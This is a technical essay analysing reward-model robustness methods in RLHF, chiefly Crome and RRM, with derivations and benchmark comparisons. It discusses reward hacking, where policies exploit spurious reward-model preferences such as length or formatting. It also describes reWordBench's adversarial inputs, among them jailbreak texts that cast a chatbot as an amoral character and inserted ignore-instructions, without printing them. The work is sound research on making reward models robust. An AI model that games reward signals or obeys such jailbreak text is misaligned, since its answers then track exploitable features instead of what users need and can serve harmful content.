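Formatting, like length and sycophancy, is spurious for some queries and not for others. Srivastava and colleagues give it as a typical spurious attribute, but one of the queries they print asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming, and a user who asked for a table and receives paragraphs has a worse answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, count failure to follow a requested format or length as an error. The arrow from Q to C(A) in the causal graph represents this dependence on the query. In practice, the oracle has to recognise for each query whether the format matters.

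How conciseness affects quality also depends on the query. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that each task has its own best level of conciseness and that reward falls with the squared distance from it. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the best level is 0.8 for a summary and 0.3 for a story. An answer at 0.7 then loses 0.01 points as a summary and 0.16 as a story, while an answer at 0.4 loses 0.16 as a summary and 0.01 as a story. The more concise answer is better for the summary but worse for the story, so no single weight on conciseness could be right for both.

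When a user asks for detail, length is usually a by-product of the information they want. An intervention can in principle separate length from information, but they are hard to separate in the data because answers that are both complete and short are rare. Hosking and colleagues' annotators preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. They may have valued information, or simply liked length and disliked repetition. If the user asks for exactly 500 words, however, length is itself a cause of quality.

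Researchers also disagree about attributes that seem simple. In one comparison, Srivastava and colleagues count fluency among five commonly spurious attributes, while Hosking and colleagues treat correct grammar and spelling as a minimum requirement for any answer.

### Causing the label and causing quality

The hardest case is an attribute that influences people's choices but perhaps should not. Hosking and colleagues placed hidden instructions before the queries to make five language models answer in either a cautious, uncertain tone or an authoritative, persuasive one. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers also checked a subset for errors themselves.

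The crowdworkers found factual errors in 2.2% of the authoritative answers and 7.1% of the cautious ones, while the researchers found them in 24.6% and 12.5%. The crowdworkers therefore judged the authoritative answers to be more accurate, although the researchers found errors in them about twice as often as in the cautious ones. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68.

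As Hosking and colleagues point out, that correlation alone would not show which variable influences the other. The hidden instructions are better evidence because the researchers used them to change the tone deliberately, but they changed more than tone. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The instruction also made refusals more common, though the error figures exclude those. The expert judgements came from the researchers themselves, who do not regard them as strictly unbiased. Even so, a gap of 22 percentage points for authoritative answers, compared with 5 for cautious ones, is strong evidence that a confident tone makes labellers miss errors.

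Crome's graph does not represent this effect separately. Srivastava and colleagues describe R* as the "Human Labelled or Ground Truth Reward", which treats the label and the quality as one variable. If R* is the label, assertiveness influences it and belongs in C(A). The stability assumption would not exclude assertiveness from C(A), because a bias that crowdworkers everywhere share persists when the labellers change. If R* is the quality, assertiveness can stay in SP(A), but preference data contain only people's imperfect judgements of R*.

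There is a good argument for calling assertiveness spurious. The crowdworkers who marked errors had instructions to look facts up but still missed many errors, so they fell short of a standard they had agreed to apply. Someone who asks about the dose of a medicine does not want a wrong number stated confidently. On this view, quality is what labellers would prefer if they had checked the answer properly.

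However, the crowdworkers who rated overall quality were told to use whatever criteria they thought important. Readers may reasonably value direct prose, and a correct answer with many hedges is harder to use. A developer who reclassifies this preference as a bias replaces the labellers' standard with another. Appealing to better-informed labellers doesn't always settle what the standard should be, since a doctor and a patient may both be well informed about what they need and still disagree about jargon. Veitch and colleagues say that, for the text classifiers they study, it is up to each analyst to judge whether a given dependence is spurious for a particular use.

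The findings of Hosking and colleagues count against treating confidence as a sign of accuracy, but they do not show that people are wrong to prefer the more confident of two correct answers. A causal list that follows this distinction would include accuracy, and whether it included tone would depend on the query. Such a list would not remove the bias from the labels, because Crome trains on the original preference pairs as well as the ones it generates. Wherever labellers chose a confident mistake over a cautious correct answer, the original pairs still train the reward model to prefer the mistake.

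## How can a reward model learn to ignore attributes nobody has named?

Each of Crome's causal pairs consists of an answer and the oracle's rewrite of it, which is better or worse in one causal attribute. Training on such a pair teaches the reward model to respond to that attribute. Ideally the two versions have the same length, layout and tone, so these features cancel out of the score gap and the pair doesn't change the weights on them. A reward model that already gives higher scores to answers with bullet points can therefore fit every such pair without losing that bias.

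Reducing that preference for bullet points requires training pairs whose answers differ in bullet points but whose labels don't reward them. A developer who writes such pairs one attribute at a time still needs a list of attributes. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) produces them without a list by keeping the answers and changing the query.

### Borrowing answers from other queries

RRM (robust reward model) uses a causal graph in which the preference label C can depend on a contextual signal S and an artifact A. S is how much better one answer serves the query than the other, so it depends on the query and both answers. A depends only on the answers and includes length, formatting and stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:". Liu and colleagues want a reward model whose preferences depend on S, with no arrow from A to C.

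As with accuracy and length in the earlier example, ordinary preference data cannot always reveal whether that arrow exists. Both answers in an ordinary pair also address the query, so a model can learn to reward A without using the query at all. If there is no arrow, two conditions hold:

A ⊥ C | (Y1, Y2)

A ⊥ C | S

where Y1 and Y2 are the answers. Liu and colleagues use the first condition to justify keeping two answers while varying the query, and the second to justify keeping a relevant answer as the winner while varying the loser. The first condition is weak by itself. If the two answers fully determine A, fixing them also fixes A, whether or not people's choices depend on it.

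The recipe is simple and needs no second language model. Liu and colleagues shuffle the dataset twice, which gives each query two random partners. The query and its partners bring six answers, which form fifteen pairs. Every pair goes under the original query and gets its label from one of three rules:

- If both answers belong to the query (one pair), the original winner stays the winner.
- If only one answer belongs to the query (eight pairs), that answer wins.
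- If neither answer belongs to the query (six pairs), they tie.

In the eight mixed pairs, no artifact predicts the winner by itself, whether it is length, bullet points or a quirk that nobody has noticed. Across the whole dataset, each answer appears in these pairs four times as the winner and four times as the loser, so any score that depends only on the answer has an average gap of zero between winners and losers. Because the Bradley–Terry loss is convex, the average loss of such a score cannot fall below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss from giving every answer the same score.

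Most of the new pairs are easy, so Liu and colleagues used an ordinary reward model to find the informative ones. They ran it on a random half of the new pairs and kept those where its probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. A tie is labeled 0.5, so it was kept only if the model gave one of the two irrelevant answers a probability of at least 0.7. The filter selects ties where the model rates one answer higher without justification, and nobody needs to know which attribute causes this.

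They kept about a third of the pairs they checked, and the dataset grew from 700,000 to 2.4 million pairs. This selection upsets the exact balance between preferred and rejected answers, apparently in favor of shorter ones. In the original data, the preferred answer was longer about 60% of the time, but in the new data preferred answers were shorter on average than rejected ones.

### What the borrowed answers achieved

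Liu and colleagues trained pairwise models from Gemma-2-9B-IT with and without the new pairs. Adding the pairs raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose 14 points on hard chat and 5 on safety, but fell 4 on reasoning.

The effect on policies was larger. AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark that compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's and can adjust the win rate for length. The adjusted win rate was 40.5% when the ordinary model chose the best of 64 answers and 62.8% when RRM chose. RRM's choices averaged 1,770 characters, compared with 2,992 for the ordinary model's. Policies trained with DPO had adjusted win rates of 33.5% using the ordinary model's labels and 52.5% using RRM's. ODIN, which targets length explicitly, led to a policy with 48.3%.

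Since length is a well-known problem, these results are weak evidence about attributes that nobody has named. In a more informative test, Liu and colleagues planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" at the start of about 10% of the preferred answers in the training data, then trained both RRM and an ordinary reward model. RRM's training method doesn't refer to this phrase. They then generated new answers, added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of them at random, and had each model choose the best of 8 or 64. RRM chose answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model. The result was similar when they planted bold text and an emoji in the training data and tested for the emoji. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that comparing answers with random answers to other queries is effective.

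The ties contributed little to RRM's gains. Without the ties, the adjusted win rate of the DPO policy fell only from 52.5% to 51.7%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, rose from 8.31 to 8.44.

RRM also treats every attribute that does not depend on the query as an artifact, including some that matter, such as safety, the example Liu and colleagues give. Under their rules, an unsafe answer can win because it belongs to the query, or tie with a safe one. They suggest screening the new pairs with a safety model, or with AI feedback that follows rules on safety, style and factuality. With a smaller base model, accuracy improved again on hard chat, but it did not change on safety and fell 2 points on reasoning. They suspect that quality in these two categories depends less on the query.

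### Three kinds of neutral pair

Srivastava and colleagues keep RRM's ties between irrelevant answers but replace its comparisons between relevant and irrelevant answers with causal pairs. They also tried two further kinds of neutral pair (two answers labelled as a tie), which keep the original query and rewrite an answer.

| Neutral pair | Query | Should stay fixed | Can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
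| Irrelevant-query | Unrelated to both answers | Relevance, close to zero | Everything else, including accuracy |
| Causally aligned | The original one | The causal attributes on the oracle's list | Style and other attributes that differed between the original answers |
| Paraphrase | The original one | Meaning | Wording |

An irrelevant-query neutral consists of two answers to one query, placed under an unrelated query. In one printed example, two versions of an answer about themes in the English Renaissance comedy *The Chances* appear under a programmer's question about two serial connection standards. One version covers the themes in more detail, but neither helps the programmer, so they count as a tie.

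Two of RRM's six ties per query have the same form. Crome also makes such ties from causal pairs, because a rewrite rarely changes only one attribute. Rewriting an answer to be more complete, for example, usually makes it longer, so the causal pair rewards length as well as completeness. A tie between the same two versions under an unrelated query should counteract the reward for length. Making this tie requires no further rewriting, so a rewriting error can't make its label wrong.

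A causally aligned neutral keeps the original query. A language model describes how the two answers differ in each causal attribute, then rewrites the worse answer to remove those differences while keeping its structure. The rewrite should have the content of the better answer and the style of the worse one, so it counts as a tie with the better answer.

Srivastava and colleagues inspected the rewrites and found that they match the content imperfectly, and the tie label is wrong wherever one answer is still better. Rewriting also removes some spurious differences along with the causal ones. If the worse answer was shorter because it left out three facts, adding them makes it about as long as the better answer, and the reward model learns nothing about length from the pair. The tie also depends on the oracle's list of causal attributes. If the oracle left format off the list when a user had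 asked for a table, a tie between a table and a paragraph would train the reward model to ignore the user's request.

A paraphrase neutral pairs an answer with a reworded version of itself. Rewording may change the meaning, which would again make the label wrong. The printed prompt also includes an instruction for the language model to maintain the style, so layout and tone probably change little and the reward model learns mainly to ignore word choice.

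### The tie term

Crome trains on preference pairs and neutral pairs with a single loss. If Δ is the gap between the scores of two answers, the intended form is

L = Σ −ln σ(Δ) + λ Σ −½ [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)]

The left sum covers the original preference pairs and the causal pairs, where Δ is the better answer's score minus the worse one's. The right sum covers the neutral pairs and has weight λ, which is 1 in the experiments.

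For a neutral pair, the loss is the average of the loss if the first answer had won and the loss if the second had won. It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 1.13 when they differ by 2 and 2.02 when they differ by 4, so the model minimizes it by giving both answers the same score.

The formula has a minus sign in front of λ in both the preprint and the conference version. As written, it would reward the model for widening the gap between tied answers without limit. This must be a sign error, because Srivastava and colleagues explain that the term should bring the gap close to zero.

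Ties reduce an unwanted weight without removing it, because the original preference pairs remain in the training data. In the earlier example of ten pairs, the five tax questions gave length a weight of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If length has the same weight under every query, adding five ties between a longer and a shorter answer lowers that weight to 0.62, and adding twenty lowers it to 0.24.

Ties can also correct a weight that RRM's mixed pairs barely affect. Suppose a model scores relevant answers 5 points above irrelevant ones and adds 1 point for a stock phrase. An original pair in which only the winner has the phrase pushes the phrase's weight up by σ(−1) = 0.27. A mixed pair in which only the irrelevant answer has it pushes the weight down by only σ(−4) = 0.02, because the relevant answer still scores 4 points higher, so the loss is already small. A tie in which one answer has the phrase pushes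 the weight down by σ(1) − ½ = 0.23.

The filter may reconcile this with the finding that RRM hardly needed its ties. It discards mixed pairs that the ordinary model already judges confidently. On the remaining pairs, the ordinary model gives the winner a probability of at most 0.8, so the push is at least 0.2.

### What an irrelevant query cannot teach

The calculation with the tax questions assumed that length has the same weight under every query. A reward model need not work that way. Consider the reward

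r = relevance × (accuracy + bullet points)

where each term is 1 or 0. Under an unrelated query, relevance is 0, so every answer scores 0 and every irrelevant-query neutral has the lowest possible loss. Under its own query, an accurate answer gets 2 points with bullet points and 1 without. An inaccurate answer with bullet points also gets 1, the same as an accurate answer without them. A policy can therefore still gain reward by adding bullet points, although the reward model satisfies every tie.

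Training on Crome's data even pushes the model towards such a formula. The same two answers can appear as a causal pair under their own query, where the more accurate one wins, and as a tie under an unrelated query. A score that simply adds accuracy and bullet points gives the same difference between the answers under both queries, so it cannot fit both labels. The model has to learn to count accuracy only in relevant answers. Multiplying by relevance does this, but the ties do not determine whether bullet points belong inside the bracket. If bullet points are more common among the preferred answers in the original data, training on those pairs tends to put them inside.

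Srivastava and colleagues describe the effect of the ties similarly in their appendix. For example, they write that a reward model that has learned to reward bullet points learns from the ties to do so only when the content is relevant. They leave formal guarantees of invariance to spurious attributes to future work.

RRM has the same gap. The reward relevance × (1 + accuracy + bullet points) ranks every relevant answer above every irrelevant one and fits all fourteen new pairs for each query, even though it rewards bullet points in relevant answers. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that training on their data leaves no arrow from A to C in their causal graph. But a preference for bullet points that applies only to relevant answers depends on the query, so it would belong to the contextual signal S, which the proof does not address.

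Training may not find a particular reward just because it fits the data, and the planted-phrase test provides some evidence on this. Language models wrote every candidate answer in that test in response to its query. If RRM had learned only to withhold credit from irrelevant answers, it should have chosen answers with the phrase as often as the ordinary model did. It chose them less often, so some of the invariance carried over to relevant answers. However, the test used the full set of RRM's new pairs, so it does not show how much the ties contributed.

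Pairs that keep the answers with their original query could close the gap. Suppose the better of two answers uses bullet points and the worse one is plain prose. A causally aligned neutral pairs the better answer with a prose rewrite of the worse one that has the same content as the better answer, and labels the two as a tie. The reward in the example gives the bulleted answer 2 points and the rewrite 1 point. The loss is then 0.81, compared with 0.69 for equal scores, so training reduces the credit for bullet points. This works without anyone naming bullet points, but the original answers must differ in their use of them and the rewrite must preserve that difference. Paraphrase neutrals could do the same if the paraphrasing prompt asked for a change of style.

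### Which neutral pairs helped

Srivastava and colleagues trained five versions of the pairwise Crome model, one on causal pairs alone and four with different neutral pairs added. The table gives each version's lead over RRM in percentage points.

| Training pairs added to the original data | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| Causal pairs only | +3.5 | +9.2 |
| Causal pairs and irrelevant-query neutrals | +5.4 | +8.1 |
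| Causal pairs and paraphrase neutrals | +3.3 | +9.9 |
| Causal pairs and causally aligned neutrals | +3.4 | +12.5 |
| Causal pairs, irrelevant-query and aligned neutrals | +4.6 | +11.3 |

Only the version that combines irrelevant-query and aligned neutrals outperforms causal pairs alone on both RewardBench and reWordBench, although the paper states that all the versions with neutral pairs outperform causal pairs alone. Paraphrase neutrals and aligned neutrals are slightly behind on RewardBench, and irrelevant-query neutrals are behind on reWordBench.

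These deficits may all be due to chance. Crome's average on RewardBench had a standard deviation of 0.09 points over three training runs, so gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 points mean little. On reWordBench, the version with irrelevant-query neutrals leads by 8.1 points, but Srivastava and colleagues elsewhere give its lead as 9.1, which would almost close its gap to the version with causal pairs alone. The 1.9 points that irrelevant-query neutrals add on RewardBench and the 3.3 points that aligned neutrals add on reWordBench are harder to attribute to chance.

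The gain on RewardBench from irrelevant-query neutrals comes almost entirely from hard chat. With causal pairs alone, Crome was 7.0 points behind RRM in this category, about as far behind as the ordinary model. Adding the neutrals put it 0.7 points ahead, while the other three categories changed by 0.3 points or less. RRM's largest gain over an ordinary model was also in hard chat. Mismatched queries may therefore help mainly by making the score depend more on the query, which does not stop formatting from affecting the scores of relevant answers.

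reWordBench is the better test of that indifference, because it changes the surface of the text while the answers stay with their own queries. Aligned neutrals did best there, as the bullet-point example would lead one to expect. Their cost was in reasoning, where Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 7.0 to 4.5 points. The language model may have failed to repair some of the wrong solutions it rewrote, in which case the reward model learned to score right and wrong solutions equally.

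The combined version comes within 0.8 points of the best result on RewardBench and 1.2 points of the best on reWordBench, but Srivastava and colleagues chose irrelevant-query neutrals alone for their main model. The combination looks at least as promising for a developer worried about reward hacking, though neither benchmark tests a reward model against an optimised policy.

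## What do the experiments show?

Srivastava and colleagues trained most of their reward models on UltraFeedback, which gave them about 60,000 preference pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the oracle. It named five causal attributes for each query and produced the rewrites. Adding the causal and neutral pairs brought the training set to about 3.5 times its original size. They compared Crome with RRM and with an ordinary reward model trained only on the original pairs. For each method they built a pairwise and a scalar model on three base models: Gemma-2-9B-IT, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B. They ran the training three times for Gemma-2-9B-IT and once for each of the others.

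### RewardBench

The table gives the mean accuracy of the Gemma-2-9B-IT models on RewardBench, in per cent.

| Reward model | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, pairwise | 81.22 | 97.90 | 63.64 | 77.48 | 85.88 |
| RRM, pairwise | 82.54 | 97.12 | 71.05 | 74.70 | 87.27 |
| Crome, pairwise | 87.84 | 97.54 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 |
| Ordinary, scalar | 79.14 | 97.26 | 58.85 | 69.30 | 91.17 |
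| RRM, scalar | 83.46 | 97.21 | 69.15 | 73.13 | 94.35 |
| Crome, scalar | 85.46 | 96.28 | 65.83 | 84.05 | 95.70 |

The pairwise Crome model leads RRM by 5.30 points (5.4 in the ablation of neutral pairs and in the June 2025 preprint). The four categories count equally toward the average, so safety contributes 3.11 points of the lead, reasoning 1.78 and the two chat categories together 0.42. The scalar model leads by 2.00 points, but only because of safety. On the other three categories taken together, it is about 1 point behind RRM, mainly because it is 3.32 points worse on hard chat.

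RRM's training data may hurt it on safety, because an unsafe answer can be labeled the better one just for being written for the query. The pairwise RRM model scores 2.8 points below the ordinary model on safety, although RRM improved safety in Liu and colleagues' own tests. Crome leads RRM by 12.4 points on safety, but part of that lead comes from RRM's drop, and Crome's gain over ordinary training is 9.7 points.

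Over the three runs, the averages for Crome and RRM had standard deviations of at most 0.27 points, so random variation between training runs cannot explain Crome's leads. These deviations do not include variation from the choice of test questions, which matters more in the small categories. Hard chat has 456 pairs (*CDRRM*, 2026), so pairwise Crome's lead of 1.25 points there amounts to about six pairs, and scalar Crome's deficit to about fifteen.

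The pattern is much the same with the smaller base models. Crome leads RRM by 1.1 points (pairwise) and 2.6 points (scalar) on Qwen2.5-7B, and by 4.5 and 5.5 points on Gemma-2-2B. In all six comparisons, Crome is ahead on safety, by 6.5 to 12.4 points, and on reasoning, by 1.4 to 10.0 points. It is behind on chat in five of the six and on hard chat in three.

On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, pairwise Crome was 74.0% accurate, slightly below RRM at 75.2% and the ordinary model at 74.6%. A small loss is expected when a model stops relying on spurious attributes, because those attributes still help predict labels in data from the same source, but a loss this small could also have other causes.

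### When the correct answer is shorter

On the 1,105 test pairs in which the correct answer is at least 20 tokens shorter, pairwise Crome ranked 83.1% correctly, RRM 68.6% and the ordinary model 65.3%. On the 761 pairs with a difference of at least 100 tokens, Crome ranked 83.2% correctly, while RRM's accuracy fell to 67.7% and the ordinary model's to 63.5%.

A reward model that preferred short answers would also do well on these pairs, but it would fail where the longer answer is correct. Crome does not, since its accuracy is even higher on the whole test than on these pairs. The safety pairs raise a more serious doubt, because in many of them the correct answer is a one-line refusal and the incorrect one is a full reply. A model that has learned to favor refusals would therefore look as if it had lost its length bias. A breakdown of this subset by category would settle how much of Crome's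 14.5-point lead over RRM has to do with length, but Srivastava and colleagues do not give one.

### More data and better data

Crome's training data cost more to make than RRM's. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that Gemini's output for 600,000 rewrites cost about $120, and that training an RRM model for 15 hours on eight GPUs cost about $300. To make up for the difference in data costs, they also trained RRM on 25% and 50% more preference data. RRM's accuracy on RewardBench was 82.53% with the original data, 82.76% with 25% more and 82.55% with 50% more. On reWordBench, it was 63.92%, 64.54% and 64.53%. Crome reached 87.93% on RewardBench and 73.07% on reWordBench.

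Cutting Crome's training set to four fifths or two thirds of its size lowered RewardBench accuracy by about 2 points in both cases and did not lower reWordBench accuracy. The amount of data therefore does not explain Crome's lead. RRM gained almost nothing from extra pairs of the same kind, just as ten thousand pairs would not have helped in the tax question example.

Changing the source of the data made far more difference. Srivastava and colleagues retrained all three models on 20,000 random queries from Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a stronger preference dataset. Averaged over the four RewardBench categories, the ordinary model scored 85.4%, RRM 88.6% and Crome 90.4%. On reWordBench, they scored 76.4%, 79.7% and 81.6%. Crome still came first on both benchmarks, but its lead over RRM shrank to 1.8 and 1.9 points.

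The ordinary model ranked 75.5% of safety pairs correctly when trained on 20,000 queries from UltraFeedback, and 88.7% when trained on 20,000 from Skywork. The second result is slightly higher than Crome's with all of UltraFeedback. The ordinary model trained on Skywork also did better on reWordBench than Crome trained on UltraFeedback. Some of what Crome adds to UltraFeedback may therefore be content that the dataset lacks, such as clear examples of when to refuse. A developer with better preference data should expect a smaller benefit.

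### How reWordBench changes the text

Nine of the 28 transformations in Wu and colleagues' reWordBench follow fixed templates. One puts ten quotation marks on each side of the text, another adds spaces around punctuation, and three append a random Twitter handle, a random web address or a string of empty phrases such as "and true is true". Two insert the better answer, with an instruction to ignore it, before or after the query. The last two encode the query by shifting every letter 13 places or 2 places along the alphabet.

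Ten transformations imitate ordinary noise. Three of them paraphrase the text with a language model, machine-translate it into Spanish and back five times, or use speech software to read it aloud and transcribe it. The others delete words, introduce various typing errors, or replace letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets.

The last nine apply only to code, mathematics or safety. One shortens Python programs without changing what they do. Another writes the comment "# bad" after every line of the better program and "# good" after every line of the worse one, and a milder version writes "# bad" in both. A fourth appends the worse program to the better one and the better to the worse. The appended code never runs, because each original program ends in a return statement. A fifth swaps the answer formats in mathematics, as described earlier. The four for safety each put a "jailbreak"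 text before the query, such as one telling the chatbot to play an amoral character who never refuses.

Wu and colleagues tested these transformations on ten leading reward models of December 2024. Adding a Twitter handle changed the accuracy of nine models by at most 2 points. The "bad" and "good" comments lowered the accuracy of all ten from 70–99% to 10–63%. Of the seven models that score answers directly, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations, so RewardBench rankings are a poor guide to which model is best on slightly altered text.

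### Crome on reWordBench

Wu and colleagues had not released the benchmark, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it after consulting them. They used OpenAI models for the paraphrases, translations and transcriptions, and they report results for 23 transformations, grouping several kinds of typing error as one. Their accuracies therefore can't be compared with those in the original paper, but Crome, RRM and the ordinary model can still be compared with one another.

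Pairwise Crome on Gemma-2-9B-IT beat RRM on 21 of the 23 transformations and by 9.1 points on average. (The averages that Srivastava and colleagues report elsewhere imply a lead of 8.0 points.) Most of the 9.1-point lead comes from three of the four jailbreak texts, where Crome led by 28.0, 50.1 and 50.7 points. Without those three, the average lead was 4.1 points. With the appended code, Crome did 31.1 points worse than RRM. The median lead, which such extremes hardly affect, was 5.6 points.

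The other five models show which of these large differences recur. The table gives Crome's lead over RRM in percentage points.

| Base model and type | Average | Swapped maths formats | Jailbreak 2 | Jailbreak 3 | Jailbreak 4 | Appended code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, pairwise | +9.1 | +24.5 | +50.1 | +28.0 | +50.7 | −31.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, scalar | +5.2 | +17.5 | −7.1 | +2.7 | +17.5 | +0.6 |
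| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | +3.0 | +15.2 | −4.5 | −9.0 | +20.6 | +19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scalar | +8.4 | +24.6 | +8.8 | +13.8 | +15.5 | +5.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | +5.0 | +13.7 | +11.4 | +10.5 | +9.7 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, scalar | +5.4 | +18.5 | −2.4 | −12.7 | +21.0 | −3.7 |

Neither the 50-point gains nor the 31-point loss is typical. Crome scores below RRM on the second jailbreak text in three of the six comparisons and on the third in two. The jailbreak results are also limited because Wu and colleagues apply these texts only to safety examples in which the correct answer is a refusal. A reward model that always preferred refusals would get them all right.

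The swapped formats are better evidence. Crome leads RRM by 14 to 25 points in all six comparisons. Greater skill at mathematics would also help on these pairs, but probably not by this much, because Crome's lead on the reasoning category of RewardBench, which mixes mathematics with code, is smaller in every case. With the scalar Gemma-2-9B-IT model, for example, the lead is 1.4 points there and 17.5 on the swapped formats. RRM probably relies more on the format than Crome does. Crome's recipe contains no instruction about boxes or headings, so this result is close to the method's aim of reducing dependence on attributes that nobody has specified. Paraphrasing gives a smaller but equally consistent lead of 3.8 to 8.2 points.

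However, a model can be more accurate on altered text just because it is more accurate on the original text, so the fall in accuracy between the two is a better measure of robustness. For the pairwise models, Srivastava and colleagues report falls of 19.8% for Crome, 21.5% for RRM and 21.8% for the ordinary model. For the scalar models, the falls are 18.8%, 20.8% and 19.8%, respectively. By this measure, Crome is only slightly more robust than the ordinary model, and scalar RRM is slightly less robust.

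### Choosing among several answers

Srivastava and colleagues first used best-of-N selection to test whether any of this helps when a policy's answers depend on the reward model. Gemma-2-9B-IT generated N answers to each of the 2,985 RewardBench queries. The pairwise reward model compared each answer, in random order, with the best so far and kept the one it preferred. GPT-4 then compared the answer Crome selected with the one another reward model selected.

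| N | Crome wins against ordinary model | Crome loses | Tie | Crome wins against RRM | Crome loses | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 28.0% | 14.1% | 57.8% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 34.4% | 17.2% | 48.5% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 38.5% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 45.5% | 22.0% | 32.5% |

Crome's win rate rises with N, but so does its loss rate, because there are fewer ties, presumably because two reward models seldom pick the same answer out of 32. Excluding ties, Crome wins 66% to 67% of comparisons at every N against either of the other models. That is a solid result, but Crome's share should have grown with N if the other models were misled by more and more spurious attributes while Crome resisted them.

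N = 32 may be too small to show such a trend. The selected answers are then only about 2.5 nats from the original policy (KL divergence measured with natural logarithms) if the reward model ranks answers consistently, which a pairwise model may not do. No method of choosing among 32 answers can take the policy further than ln 32, or about 3.5 nats. An attribute that occurs in one answer in a thousand has only a 3% chance of appearing among 32 answers, so the tests can hardly detect it, although Srivastava and colleagues present them as evidence of robustness to rare spurious attributes.

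The reward models also selected answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These answers can be checked against known solutions, so the results don't depend on a judge's preferences. Crome chose correct answers more often than RRM and the ordinary model when selecting from 2 to 16 candidates. The differences were small, with all accuracies between roughly 85% and 89%.

### Harmful requests

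WildGuardTest contains harmful and harmless requests. A separate classifier checks whether the selected answer complies with a harmful request, which counts as a successful attack, and whether the policy has refused a harmless one.

With every reward model, attacks succeeded more often as N grew. Between N = 2 and N = 32, the success rate rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary model, from 32.5% to 41.7% with RRM, and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome. Crome's advantage over the ordinary model grew from 0.6 to 2.7 points, which Srivastava and colleagues count as an improvement in safety. Crome is safer relative to the alternatives, but a developer who used it to pick the best of 32 answers would still serve more harmful answers than one who used it to pick the better of two.

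Refusals of harmless requests fell over the same range, from 7.6% to 6.0% with Crome and from 7.4% to 5.8% with the ordinary model. All three reward models therefore seem to score compliant answers higher, whether or not the request is harmful. The results are also evidence that Crome does not simply score refusals higher than the other models do, because fewer attacks succeeded with Crome while harmless requests were refused at most 0.9 percentage points more often.

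A lead of 10 to 12 points in ranking RewardBench's safety pairs produced a difference of less than 3 points in harmful answers. Each RewardBench pair has a clearly good and a clearly bad answer, whereas 32 answers from one policy may be much harder to tell apart, and for some requests they may include no refusals.

### Training a policy

For the last policy test, Srivastava and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-IT with three rounds of on-policy DPO. In each round, the policy generated four answers per query for the reward model to label. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval 2.

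| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4% | 77.7% | 3,572 |
| ODIN | 41.5% | 38.5% | 1,866 |
| RRM | 56.2% | 79.6% | 3,774 |
| Crome | 59.9% | 78.5% | 3,445 |

Crome's policy has the highest length-controlled win rate, 3.7 points above RRM's. Without the length correction, its win rate is 1.1 points below RRM's, so its lead depends on how well the correction works. Its answers are 4% shorter than those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, a smaller difference than one might expect given the large difference on test pairs with a shorter correct answer. Srivastava and colleagues give no figures for the policy before DPO, so we can't tell how much of the length came from training.

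ODIN removed the reward for length, and its policy wrote answers about half as long, but it came last on both win rates. But in Liu and colleagues' tests of RRM, ODIN led to a much better policy than the ordinary reward model did. The reward models in the two studies learned from different preference data, which can evidently reverse the ranking of two methods. So a lead of 3.7 points from one comparison without error bars is uncertain.

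Both kinds of policy test used Gemma-2-9B-IT as the policy and as the base of the reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning can give much worse results when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. Crome may therefore have done better in these tests than it would with a policy from another family, but so may the reward models it was compared with.

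Srivastava and colleagues do not report training a policy with PPO or a similar reinforcement learning algorithm, and they do not plot true quality against distance from the original policy. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tracks a gold reward while policies train against several reward models on mathematics. With the baseline reward models, the gold reward declined to varying degrees during training, and with one of them it diverged sharply from the reward the policy was earning. It is not known whether Crome would delay such a decline, prevent it or make no difference. This cannot be inferred from Crome's RewardBench scores, because among the top models examined in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies.

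### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 is a harder test that Malik and colleagues built largely from unpublished queries by real users. Most of its 1,865 queries come with one correct and three incorrect answers, so guessing gives 25%. Four of its six domains are factuality, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions, such as to avoid the letter "u". The fifth, focus, tests whether an answer stays on topic. The sixth, ties, has queries with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well on ties, a reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one and keep the gap between right and wrong answers larger than the spread among the right ones.

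| Domain | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 58.74 | 55.79 | 65.26 |
| Safety | 54.89 | 57.33 | 66.67 |
| Mathematics | 63.93 | 66.12 | 61.75 |
| Precise instructions | 33.75 | 37.50 | 31.87 |
| Focus | 58.59 | 75.15 | 73.94 |
| Ties | 77.94 | 79.90 | 81.86 |
| Average | 57.97 | 61.97 | 63.56 |

Crome leads RRM by 1.6 points here, much less than on RewardBench. It gains more than 9 points on both factuality and safety, but scores below even the ordinary model on mathematics and precise instructions. Those two domains have only 183 and 160 queries, and Crome trails RRM by eight or nine queries in each, so chance could explain the deficit. Still, Crome's large gain in reasoning on RewardBench did not carry over to mathematics here.

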